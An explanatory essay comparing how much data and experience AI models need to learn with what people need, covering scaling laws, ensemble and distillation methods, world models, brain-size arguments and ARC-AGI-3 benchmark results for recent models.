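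The learning method made a large difference. V-JEPA2, another design that learns from video, was much worse at predicting the effects of a hand's movements when trained on the same children's video. It predicted them nearly perfectly when trained on its usual, much larger collection, so more data made up for a less efficient method on this task.

Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have supplied the equivalent of their design, a general learning rule plus some short procedures for reading out distance or movement. Such instructions would easily fit into a genome. But people wrote these procedures, and the network learned no words or named concepts. The researchers also compared the network with other machines, not with children, and didn't test whether it treats a hidden object as still existing.

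### Adding one skill to a trained model

Patel argues that a pretrained model still needs more practice than an educated person to learn a new skill. The person can learn another programming language without 100 different professors, he writes, but the model needs help on that scale. If trillions of tokens only gave a model what a person gets from evolution, the senses and school, both should need about the same amount of practice to learn the next skill.

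As evidence, he points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, companies that supply AI developers with training data. The companies recruit people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic reviews of company mergers, and specialists in dozens of other narrow tasks. The industry earns billions of dollars a year from this work. If models could learn office skills from one good manual, developers would have little reason to pay for the work.

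The size of this remaining gap is very uncertain. A student might attempt a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts, so the ratio for a single problem is somewhere between 50 and several thousand. The model also works through many more problems, but most of its attempts are repeated computation on the same problem. The ratio of different problems and solutions that someone has to supply could be much smaller or larger than the ratio of attempts.

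Developers also have reason to buy more data than a model needs to become competent. A model that serves millions of customers should handle nearly all document formats, while a new employee has to learn only those of one office. The amount developers buy is therefore an upper limit on what a model needs to match one employee, and the true figure could be far lower.

In robotics, the ratio depends heavily on what counts as practice. Patel writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended jobs with one. The AI has had at least several hundred thousand times as much practice as the person if only the lessons count, but a few dozen times as much if the person's 100,000 waking hours before the first lesson count too. Both ratios understate the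 difference, because the AI still can't do the jobs.

To measure the gap properly, researchers would give an educated person and a pretrained model the same lessons in a skill new to both, then count how many examples each needs to reach the same standard. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar with unfamiliar games, but nobody has done it for a range of ordinary jobs. Patel estimates that people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than current models. Even the lower end of that range is a guess when applied to teaching a trained model one new skill, because a model can sometimes learn a simple new notation from a single example, as a person can.

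## Can more processing power make up for inefficient learning?

Extra computation can replace some of the data a language model needs. In the best controlled experiments so far, it has cut the data needed by a factor of about ten, sometimes with thousands of times more arithmetic. That is a large reduction, but far smaller than the data gap between leading models and people, which is a factor of 100,000 or more.

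### The Chinchilla scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. They used their findings to design a model called Chinchilla, which gave the formula its name:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly, on average, a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on.

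E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink. Hoffmann's team estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the fit and corrected the exponents to 0.348 and 0.366.

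Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives it a loss of about 1.97. About 1.82 of this is E, and the rest comes in nearly equal parts from limited size and limited data.

### What an infinitely large model would save

A larger model can reach the same loss with less data, because its size term is smaller and its data term can therefore be larger. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data.

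His argument starts from a compute-optimal model, one whose size and data give the lowest possible loss for a fixed amount of training computation. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed budget, 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent less data. At the best split, a small shift in either direction gains nothing. The reduction in the size term must therefore exactly cancel the increase in the data term. A 1 percent change in N changes the size term by a percent of its value, and a 1 percent change in D changes the data term by b percent of its value, so

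a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The size term is then b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears and the data term can grow to fill the whole amount. Writing D′ for the smaller quantity of data that is now enough,

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, so D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

This ratio is about 8.5 with the original exponents and about 7.1 with the corrected ones. An infinitely large Chinchilla would still need about 200 billion tokens. The same reasoning with the corrected exponents gives the savings for models of finite size.

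| Model size, compared with the compute-optimal model | Data needed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.5 times less | 2.9 times more |
| 100 times larger | 5.3 times less | 19 times more |
| 1,000 times larger | 6.3 times less | 160 times more |
| Infinitely large | 7.1 times less | infinite |

The first tenfold increase in size is a good bargain, but later ones save very little.

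Patel's tenfold limit depends on how much training data per parameter the starting model uses. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions models with 2,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the Chinchilla recipe. By the formula above, an infinitely large model could match one of these with nearly 180 times less data. But by Patel's estimates of their size and training data, the largest models are fairly close to the Chinchilla ratio, so his limit is roughly right for them.

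The formula also describes only one way of training, in which a model reads mostly fresh text. Gwern, replying to Patel's argument in the discussion of *Scaling Hypothesis 2*, calls the extrapolation only "a loose lower bound" on how efficiently neural networks could learn. A better training method could have a smaller B or a larger b. Halving B would cut the data needed by a factor of 6.6 at any scale. A larger b would help more in the long run, because the saving would grow with the amount of data.

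### Reading the same text many times

The simplest way to replace data with computation is to train on the same text again. Each example changes the model's weights only slightly, so one pass leaves much of the text's information unlearned. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that up to four passes are almost as useful as the same amount of fresh text. After that, the gains quickly fade.

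Too many passes also make a model overfit, meaning it memorises details of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues studied how far computation could help if this problem were solved. They gave their models only 200 million tokens of web text (about 150 million words, close to Patel's estimate of what a person encounters by adulthood) but put no limit on computation.

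With standard methods, training for more passes over the same data eventually raised the loss, and so did using larger models. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then increased the weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training and makes memorisation harder. The best value was up to 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models kept improving. From a fitted curve, the researchers estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for standard training.

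They did better still with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions they averaged. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens, but with different random starting weights and the text in a different order. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each was enough to beat the loss predicted for a single, infinitely large model.

Averaging helps because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose one model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.1 in the other half, while a second model has the opposite strengths. Each model's average loss is about 1.7 bits per word. Their averaged prediction always gives the correct word a probability of 0.5, so its loss is only one bit per word. Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that explains why they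 do: when several clues in the data would each be enough to make a prediction, a single network tends to learn just one of them, and networks with different starting points learn different ones.

Extrapolating the fitted curves to an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models gave a loss of 3.17. Standard training would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match that. The largest ensemble the researchers built had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it did as well as standard training on 3.75 times as much text.

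An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues therefore used distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns from a mix of the original data and text that the trained models have written. One student with 300 million parameters kept 83 percent of the improvement from an eight-model ensemble. A student the same size as a single teacher even did better than its teacher. The teacher's text contained no new facts about the world, so the student must have learned more from the original data.

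The savings stayed above fivefold when the researchers increased the text to 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted exponents for data were almost the same with and without the extra computation, at 0.23 to 0.24. In the Chinchilla formula, their methods reduced B but barely changed b. If this continues, the saving will remain about fivefold at trillions of tokens.

The saving was apparently larger when Kim and colleagues took an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on mathematical text. An eight-model ensemble averaged 40.6 percent on three maths tests after training on 4 billion tokens, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion. They describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. But not all of the improvement came from extra computation. The standard settings were poor for a small dataset, and updating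 the weights after smaller batches of examples raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent on the same 4 billion tokens.

### The Slowrun contest

The research company Q Labs turned this kind of experiment into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Competitors train models on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. On 19 March 2026 the company announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens, ten times as much text.

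The contest has several categories with different limits on computation, so comparing them shows what more processing power adds. The table shows the records Q Labs had listed by early May 2026. Each machine has eight H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI.

| Training time | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes on one machine | 3.332 |
| 1 hour on one machine | 3.195 |
| 2 hours on one machine | 3.144 |
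| 68 hours on four machines | 3.001 |

Going from 15 minutes to an hour took four times the computation and lowered the loss by 0.137. Going from two hours to the unlimited record took 136 times the computation but lowered the loss by only 0.143.

Better methods helped about as much as more computation. The first one-hour entry, in February, had a loss of 3.402. By late April, competitors had reduced it to 3.195 within the same time limit, mainly by changing the network's design, shuffling the text differently and adjusting the training settings. This reduction is about half of the total improvement from 3.402 to 3.001.

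The tenfold saving in text also required much more computation. The March record took about 44 hours on two machines. By the organisers' figures, one hour on a single machine is 100 times the computation used to train a simple model that reads the text once, so the record used almost 9,000 times as much. Training the simple model on ten times as much text would use only about ten times as much computation, so that is the better option for anyone who can get more text.

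In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised the saving to 12.9-fold in June. They took their main idea from Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over many possible explanations of the data. Training every member of an ensemble from scratch is wasteful, so they made many members from each training run. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. When the rate was low, the model settled into one solution and they saved a copy. Raising the rate then pushed the model towards a different solution.

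Each new copy also learned from the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next word, which contain more information than the correct word alone. If the next word is "sofa", for example, the previous copy's probabilities may show that "couch" was nearly as likely and "Tuesday" much less likely. Finally, the researchers used a small amount of separate text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions. The best small groups often included copies that were mediocre on their own but made up for the others' mistakes.

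This better algorithm matched the data efficiency of an older ensemble with about 56 passes over the data instead of 256. But extra computation soon stopped helping much. With 256 passes, the algorithm was about 12 times as data-efficient as the simple baseline, and nearly four times as many passes raised that only to 12.9.

The resulting models are still weak. The best one correctly answered 49 percent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science in which most questions have four options. Its training data contained 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, somewhat fewer than a 12-year-old has encountered.

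Beyond some point, adding chips may also fail to speed up this kind of training, because each weight update depends on the one before. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best results with unlimited computation can require an impractically long series of these updates. The experiments used fairly small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the problem could be different in larger ones.

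### Rewriting the text

A model can also generate new training text from the text it already has. In 2025, a team including Yang introduced a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It finds pairs of related documents in a collection of text, such as two articles about the same discovery, and trains a model to write one document of each pair when given the other. That model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and these become additional training data.

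Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so the model gets no direct practice in recognising when two of them express the same idea. Writing one from the other provides that practice. The team trained models with 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Their method gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given. The first additional text usually helps more than the last, so 60 percent of the improvement doesn't mean the method was worth 12 times as much text.

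*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 4.1 percentage points higher when trained on synthetic text generated from a small dataset than when trained repeatedly on the dataset itself. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the Chinchilla formula to calculate when a developer should stop repeating text and start paraphrasing it.

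Multiplying all these savings together would overstate the total. Repetition, ensembles, distillation and paraphrasing are all ways to extract information that the first reading missed, so each leaves less for the others. The 12.9-fold result already combines several of these methods.

### Practising in a learned simulation

Outside language, world models do the most to reduce the amount of real experience a program needs. The program first uses real experience to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions. It can then practise in the resulting simulation as often as its processing power allows.

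EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues developed in 2024, uses a world model to play Atari games. Before each move, it simulates the results of several possible actions and spends more time on the promising ones. It also revisits recordings of its earlier games and uses its improved world model to work out what it should have done. After about two hours of real play per game, its median score across 26 games was 1.29 times the human benchmark.

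It beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, a detective game with very few rewards, it scored 100 points against a human score of about 70,000. A world model can help a program learn more from its experience, but it helps little if the program never finds anything worth practising.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap took this approach further in 2025 with Dreamer 4, which learned the video game Minecraft entirely from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse movements and key presses. After learning to predict how the picture would change, it practised inside its own predictions. It then managed to mine diamonds in the real game, which takes a long series of steps. It did much better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data to imitate people. Its world model, the part that makes the predictions, also learned most of what it needed about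 the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included mouse and keyboard data.

These programs need less data because learning how a world works can take much less experience than learning to act well in it. A person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but needs years to play well. With a good enough world model, a computer can do that practice without further contact with the real world.

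Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, doubts that such results make machines and people more alike. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 games and imagined the rest, he says, the 40 million games would still be an important fact about how it learns. People can't imagine that many games. That is a fair point about how closely machines resemble people, but the imagined games would still be useful to an engineer who is short of data.

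Building the world model is the harder problem. Szabo's warning about simulated circuits applies here too, because a program that practises in an inaccurate simulation may learn tricks that work only there. Atari games and Minecraft are small worlds with fixed rules, but nobody has yet demonstrated a world model that covers the range of tasks a language model does, such as negotiating a contract or managing a project. When AI companies use reinforcement learning, they mostly choose tasks where running the real thing takes few resources, such as testing a piece of code.

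### Are brains just bigger?

If bigger models need less data, perhaps people learn efficiently because their brains are so large. The brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 20 to 30 times as many as the largest models have parameters. One critic of Byrnes, writing on LessWrong in 2026, argues that evolution produced very large networks that learn from very little data because an animal gets only one lifetime of experience but can grow more connections by using more energy. AI companies are in the opposite position, since they can get more text but have to pay for every parameter.

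The critic thinks self-driving cars show the importance of network size. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software, and both Tesla and Waymo train their systems in learned simulations. But the network that steers the car has to run on a computer inside it. Tesla's current hardware can hold about 32 billion parameters, and the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. The critic gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience.

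It's uncertain whether a synapse is equivalent to a parameter. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) found that imitating a detailed simulation of a single neuron took a network of five to eight layers, which suggests that the brain is equivalent to an even larger network than its synapse count implies. But much of the neuron's detail may have nothing to do with thinking.

Even if the comparison is right, the effect of size in the Chinchilla formula is far too small to support the argument from brain size. Under that formula, a compute-optimal model made 20 times larger would still need about a quarter as much data to perform as well. The argument therefore requires a training method that makes much better use of the extra parameters.

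In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, first drafted in 2024, Gwern proposes that the brain has far more connections than the amount of data it learns from seems to justify, and that it changes them very quickly as it learns. Such a network would perform badly for a long time and memorise little, but would eventually find a solution that works well in new situations. Language models, by contrast, memorise a lot and often fail in unfamiliar cases.

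Training a network that large would not require an extraordinary amount of computation. A model with 100 trillion parameters would use about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to read 200 million words once, roughly as much as was used to train GPT-3. With the computation used to train Grok 4, it could read the same words about 3,000 times. But it would need an enormous amount of memory, and nobody knows how to train it well. It would have several hundred thousand parameters for every training token, whereas the largest models in Kim and colleagues' main experiment had seven per token.

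Those experiments give the proposal some support, because very large models kept improving on a small amount of text once the weight decay was high enough, though the improvement was levelling off. One commenter on *Scaling Hypothesis 2* objects that a network can find solutions that work in new situations without a huge surplus of parameters, as long as its weight decay and similar settings are right.

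### Byrnes and the gaming GPU

Byrnes thinks the explanation based on brain size is coherent but wrong. He says brains differ from large language models in many other ways. They keep learning throughout life, use world models to choose actions, and don't learn by directly copying the correct output, as a language model does in pretraining. The circuits of the cortex also look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He expects someone to discover a learning method closer to the brain's, which would need far less data and computation. He guesses that a machine with human-level intelligence and speed would need about one consumer gaming GPU, even to train from scratch.

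He bases this mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, not on how little data people need. In late 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chips could perform about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a reasonable figure for a gaming card. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range Carlsmith finds plausible, such a card could do 20 years' worth of the brain's computation in just over two years. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, the card would take about 22 years, and at Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15, more than 200. Byrnes's guess is possible, but it requires both an undiscovered algorithm as efficient as the brain's and a fairly low estimate of the brain's processing power.

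His critic on LessWrong thinks developers don't need such a discovery. The critic attributes most of the apparent gap to unfair comparisons and thinks developers can close most of the rest with familiar methods such as larger models, synthetic text and world models. These methods generally use more computation for each real example, so the critic expects training human-level AI to take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer GPU can provide.

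The measured results fit the critic's view better than Byrnes's. Kim and colleagues, the Slowrun competitors and the developers of EfficientZero V2 all saved data by doing more arithmetic. However, they were looking for ways to trade more arithmetic for less data, and the methods known so far don't rule out a better one. The critic's argument also depends on combining several methods, which nobody has yet done at the scale of a leading language model.

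Some methods save both data and computation, though the gains so far are modest. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on patterns from simple artificial rules before giving it any language. It then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared it better than ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text.

### A better algorithm can beat brute force

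In one idealised case, a better algorithm provably saves far more data than any of these experiments did. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) invented artificial languages simple enough for them to calculate how many examples a learner needs.

Each sentence starts as a single hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with a short string of other symbols, further rules replace each of those, and so on for L levels. The learner sees only the final string. Every symbol has m possible replacements, all equally likely. These replacements are like synonyms, since swapping one for another leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Learning the language requires discovering which strings are synonyms at every level.

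A learner can group synonyms because they appear in the same contexts. If "cat" and "dog" both tend to come before the same words, they probably belong together. A learner that predicts tokens, as language models do, finds the lowest-level synonyms fairly easily. At higher levels, it has to detect how a large hidden unit affects a single token several rules away. Each rule in between involves a random choice among m options, which weakens the connection and multiplies the number of examples needed by m. With v symbols at each level, the learner needs about v × m^(L+1) examples in total.

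Korchinski and colleagues' method gives each group of synonyms a label as soon as it finds them. It then predicts those labels, called latents, instead of the original tokens. The next level looks like the first, with labels in place of tokens, so it is no harder to learn. In total, the method needs about v × m^3 examples, however many levels there are, apart from a small logarithmic factor.

Suppose a language has ten symbols per level, ten replacements for each symbol, and seven levels. Ignoring constant factors, a learner that predicts tokens needs about a billion sentences, while one that predicts its own latents needs about 10,000. Because it processes far fewer sentences, the second learner can also save computation.

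The researchers proved their result for an algorithm that groups strings by context, under certain assumptions about the language. They then trained a neural network using the same principle and varied m. The number of examples it needed grew roughly as m^2.9, close to the predicted m^3. They also found that data2vec, an existing method in which a network predicts its own internal representations, already learns this way.

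Real languages are much less regular than the artificial ones, in which each string has only one possible parent symbol and every sentence has the same structure. An English phrase can have several meanings, and a sentence can take many forms. Methods that predict their own latents have also existed for years, and none has come close to human data efficiency. One of them, V-JEPA2, did worse than Aw and colleagues' network on children's head-camera video.

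The proof supports one part of Byrnes's position, that changing the algorithm could save far more data than extra computation has so far. It doesn't show whether the brain uses such an algorithm, or whether one could run on a gaming GPU. It also gives his critic some support, because predicting latents is an idea engineers already know how to use.

### How far a tenfold saving goes

Slowrun allows a fairly direct comparison with people, because its dataset contains about as much language as a child experiences. With a 12.9-fold saving in data, training on 100 million tokens achieves what would otherwise take about 1.3 billion. GPT-3 trained on more than 200 times that larger number, and a leading model that trains on 20 trillion tokens uses about 15,000 times as many. Extra computation has therefore closed only a small part of the gap between models and people in the amount of text used.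 The true gap is smaller for some abilities, such as basic grammar.

A tenfold saving in text would be worth more to a company that is running out of it. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. At those rates, the supply of text will take 78 years to grow tenfold. If a tenfold saving requires 9,000 times as much computation, pretraining computation will grow by that much in under seven years, and algorithms like Mandal and colleagues' should shorten the wait. This assumes that a method tested on 100 million tokens works equally well on trillions, which nobody has shown.

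Teaching a trained model a new skill is a different case, because the examples often come from human experts. The closest evidence is from maths, where Kim and colleagues' methods needed about one-seventeenth as much data as the usual approach. If the same held for expert demonstrations, a skill that now takes several hundred specialists to teach might take a few dozen. That would save AI companies a lot of money, but the model would still need far more teachers than a person, who can often learn the same skill from one colleague.

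## Do trained models now learn new tasks as quickly as people?

In one demanding test, the best models now learn from less experience than people do. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into a small video game without instructions and counts the actions the player takes to work it out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. But its weights stayed fixed, so it would have to learn the same games again if it played them later.

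### How slow training can produce a quick learner

Much of the text used in pretraining contains patterns that hold only within a single document. A novel has its own characters, and a technical manual may define abbreviations that appear nowhere else. A model that picks up such a pattern on the first page predicts the later pages better. Pretraining adjusts the weights to improve prediction, so over millions of documents the model gets better at picking up new patterns quickly.

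Training is slow, but it produces a faster kind of learning, in-context learning, which happens without changing the model's weights. Evolution likewise took a very long time to produce animals that learn to avoid a food after one bad meal. Models train on vastly more language than a child hears, but that comparison describes only the slow process of training.

Models that reason before answering can learn more from a few observations. They write down guesses, compare them with what has happened so far, and add their conclusions to the input they work from. This takes more computation but no new experience.

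In-context learning may still depend on having seen similar material in training. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the test, argues that the reasoning models of early 2026 worked well only in subjects that their training covered and that had answers a computer could check. To test learning rather than recall, the designers needed tasks unlike anything in the training data.

### Games without instructions

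The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released 135 games in March 2026. It published 25 and kept 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its own contest. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The picture changes only after the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

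The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so people can't rely on knowing that ladders are for climbing, as they could in Dubey and colleagues' game. It still helps to know that objects persist and that some things fall. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules learned earlier. To check that two games were different, the designers tested whether one program that solved both could be much shorter than two separate programs.

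The score for a level is

(h ÷ a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. An AI that matches the baseline scores 100 percent, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 percent. In tests of leading models, the foundation stops an attempt at five times the baseline, where the score has already fallen to 4 percent. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average across games.

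Squaring penalizes wasteful exploration but makes the scores harder to interpret. A model could score 63 percent by finishing every level with about 26 percent more actions than people, or by matching people on most levels and failing the rest.

The score counts only actions in the game, and a model may reason without limit between moves. The score therefore measures experience, which is part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, but not processing power.

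### From below 1 percent to nearly 100

When the test came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5 percent. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent by July. Astra's results followed in September, and the December figures below are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

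| Model | Reported | Standard setup | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. Memory matters a great deal because the pictures are large. At one token per cell, 250 pictures take about a million tokens.

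Headlines differed on what explained Astra's score. Constantin (2026) was titled *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, where "harness" means the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. The strongest evidence for that headline is that Astra scored 96.7 percent with its reasoning effort set to "none", as long as the adapter preserved its state. In the standard setup, it reached only 62.7 percent with the effort at maximum.

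The headline still goes too far. In the standard setup, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol had in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its record tripled its score, which is far too small an improvement to explain a score of 99.9 percent. Astra evidently made much better use of what it remembered.

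The standard setup is useful for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize believes that a future human-level AI should be able to manage with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

The models of early 2026 may also have been better learners than their scores suggested. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. Without changing the models' weights, they scored 99 percent on the public games with a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But those games are easier than the private ones, and whenever the first model scored below 80 on a game, the second one tried it and the better score counted, whereas people got only one attempt.

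A harness can also be fitted too closely to particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier experiment in which one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

### How Astra learned the games

Astra took notes in an algebra-like shorthand that it made up as it played. It recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In a game with rotating and extending parts, for example, it wrote down the length of each part and the order in which to change them.

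In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. Another program compared predictions with what happened. The code was a small world model like the one Dreamer 4 learned for Minecraft, except that Astra wrote it during the game.

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra averaged 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The 96 percent figure comes from the same run, which scored 98.6 percent overall. The 99.9 percent score came from a run at slightly lower effort.

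This surprised the organisers. They had expected machines to remain less action-efficient than people, because even an AI that solved a game might have to explore far more. Earlier programs fitted that expectation. The two best entries in a 2025 preview contest tried as many actions as they could to find something that worked, and the winner scored 12.58 percent. But according to ARC Prize, leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules.

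### Who the median human is

The foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Players had not seen the games before and had one attempt at each. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 participants and lists the results for all 25 public games.

The foundation often says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. But individual players finished the public games in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. In one game, only 2 of 14 players reached the end.

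The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The baseline leaves out players who got stuck, so on the later levels the "median human" is typical only of the more successful players. Astra's result is therefore more impressive than the same result would be against the median of everyone who tried.

The foundation first used a stricter baseline, the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median player because, on at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could make the best score impossible to reach. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent, so that one poor level would lower the score of an otherwise excellent game by less. These changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they can't explain the rise since March.

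The comparison may also overstate how quickly Astra learns relative to people. The players earned their bonus for finishing, not for saving moves, and pressing a key to see what happens is often easier than thinking. They would probably have pressed fewer keys if each press had cost them money. Astra also had no limit on how much computation it could use for each move.

Astra was also expensive. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human player at $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. At the human success rate on the public games, that comes to roughly $35 per finished game, a tenth of Astra's cost. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to power a brain through one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, but OpenAI's prices have to cover much more than electricity.

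Practice on similar games could have helped too. The 25 public games had been available for months, and a developer could generate many more in the same style. The foundation already suspected similar practice on its older puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 used the test's usual numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it that numbering. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, its score would be weaker evidence of how quickly it learns something completely unfamiliar. The private games were deliberately unlike the public ones, which limits this advantage but doesn't rule it out.

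ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model appears to be a genuine advance, but that the key question is how robust its world models are. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks. Hong (2026) provides some evidence for this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, finding that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

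### Bouchard on frozen skills

Ten months before Astra's release, Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025). Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and that a large collection of slowly acquired skills is no substitute because the world keeps changing.

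The main example is AlphaStar. Bouchard credits it with 60,000 years of self-play and allows a human professional a generous 23 years, which means the person learned more than 2,500 times faster. With the lower figure of 13,300 years of self-play, the ratio is about 580. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar, once trained, stopped climbing the rankings because it kept meeting the same opponents, who learned its weaknesses. Bouchard thinks a machine with fixed skills has the advantage in a five-game match, but that a person would win a hundred-game match spread over a month.

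Bouchard then argues that more data and computation can't make up for slow learning. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that increasing the reinforcement learning of language models by the same factor again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The data for many skills don't exist. Hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations, for example. AI also learns much less well from video than from text. Bouchard writes that models fail to generalise even where data are plentiful, and that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field.

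Astra is a fair test of this argument because Bouchard dismissed almost every benchmark, except perhaps the ARC tests, as meaningless for measuring progress towards general intelligence. Astra adapted to an unfamiliar situation with very little data, which current systems shouldn't be able to do if the argument is right. The evidence against the claim about new ideas is even stronger, since AI has helped settle dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics.

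It was a mistake to infer how fast a trained model learns from how much training it needed. AlphaStar learned one game and could learn only by changing its weights. After its slow training, a language model can also learn in context, at a completely different speed. Bouchard allowed that AI might one day keep learning after its release, but assumed it would still learn too slowly to be competent at most jobs.

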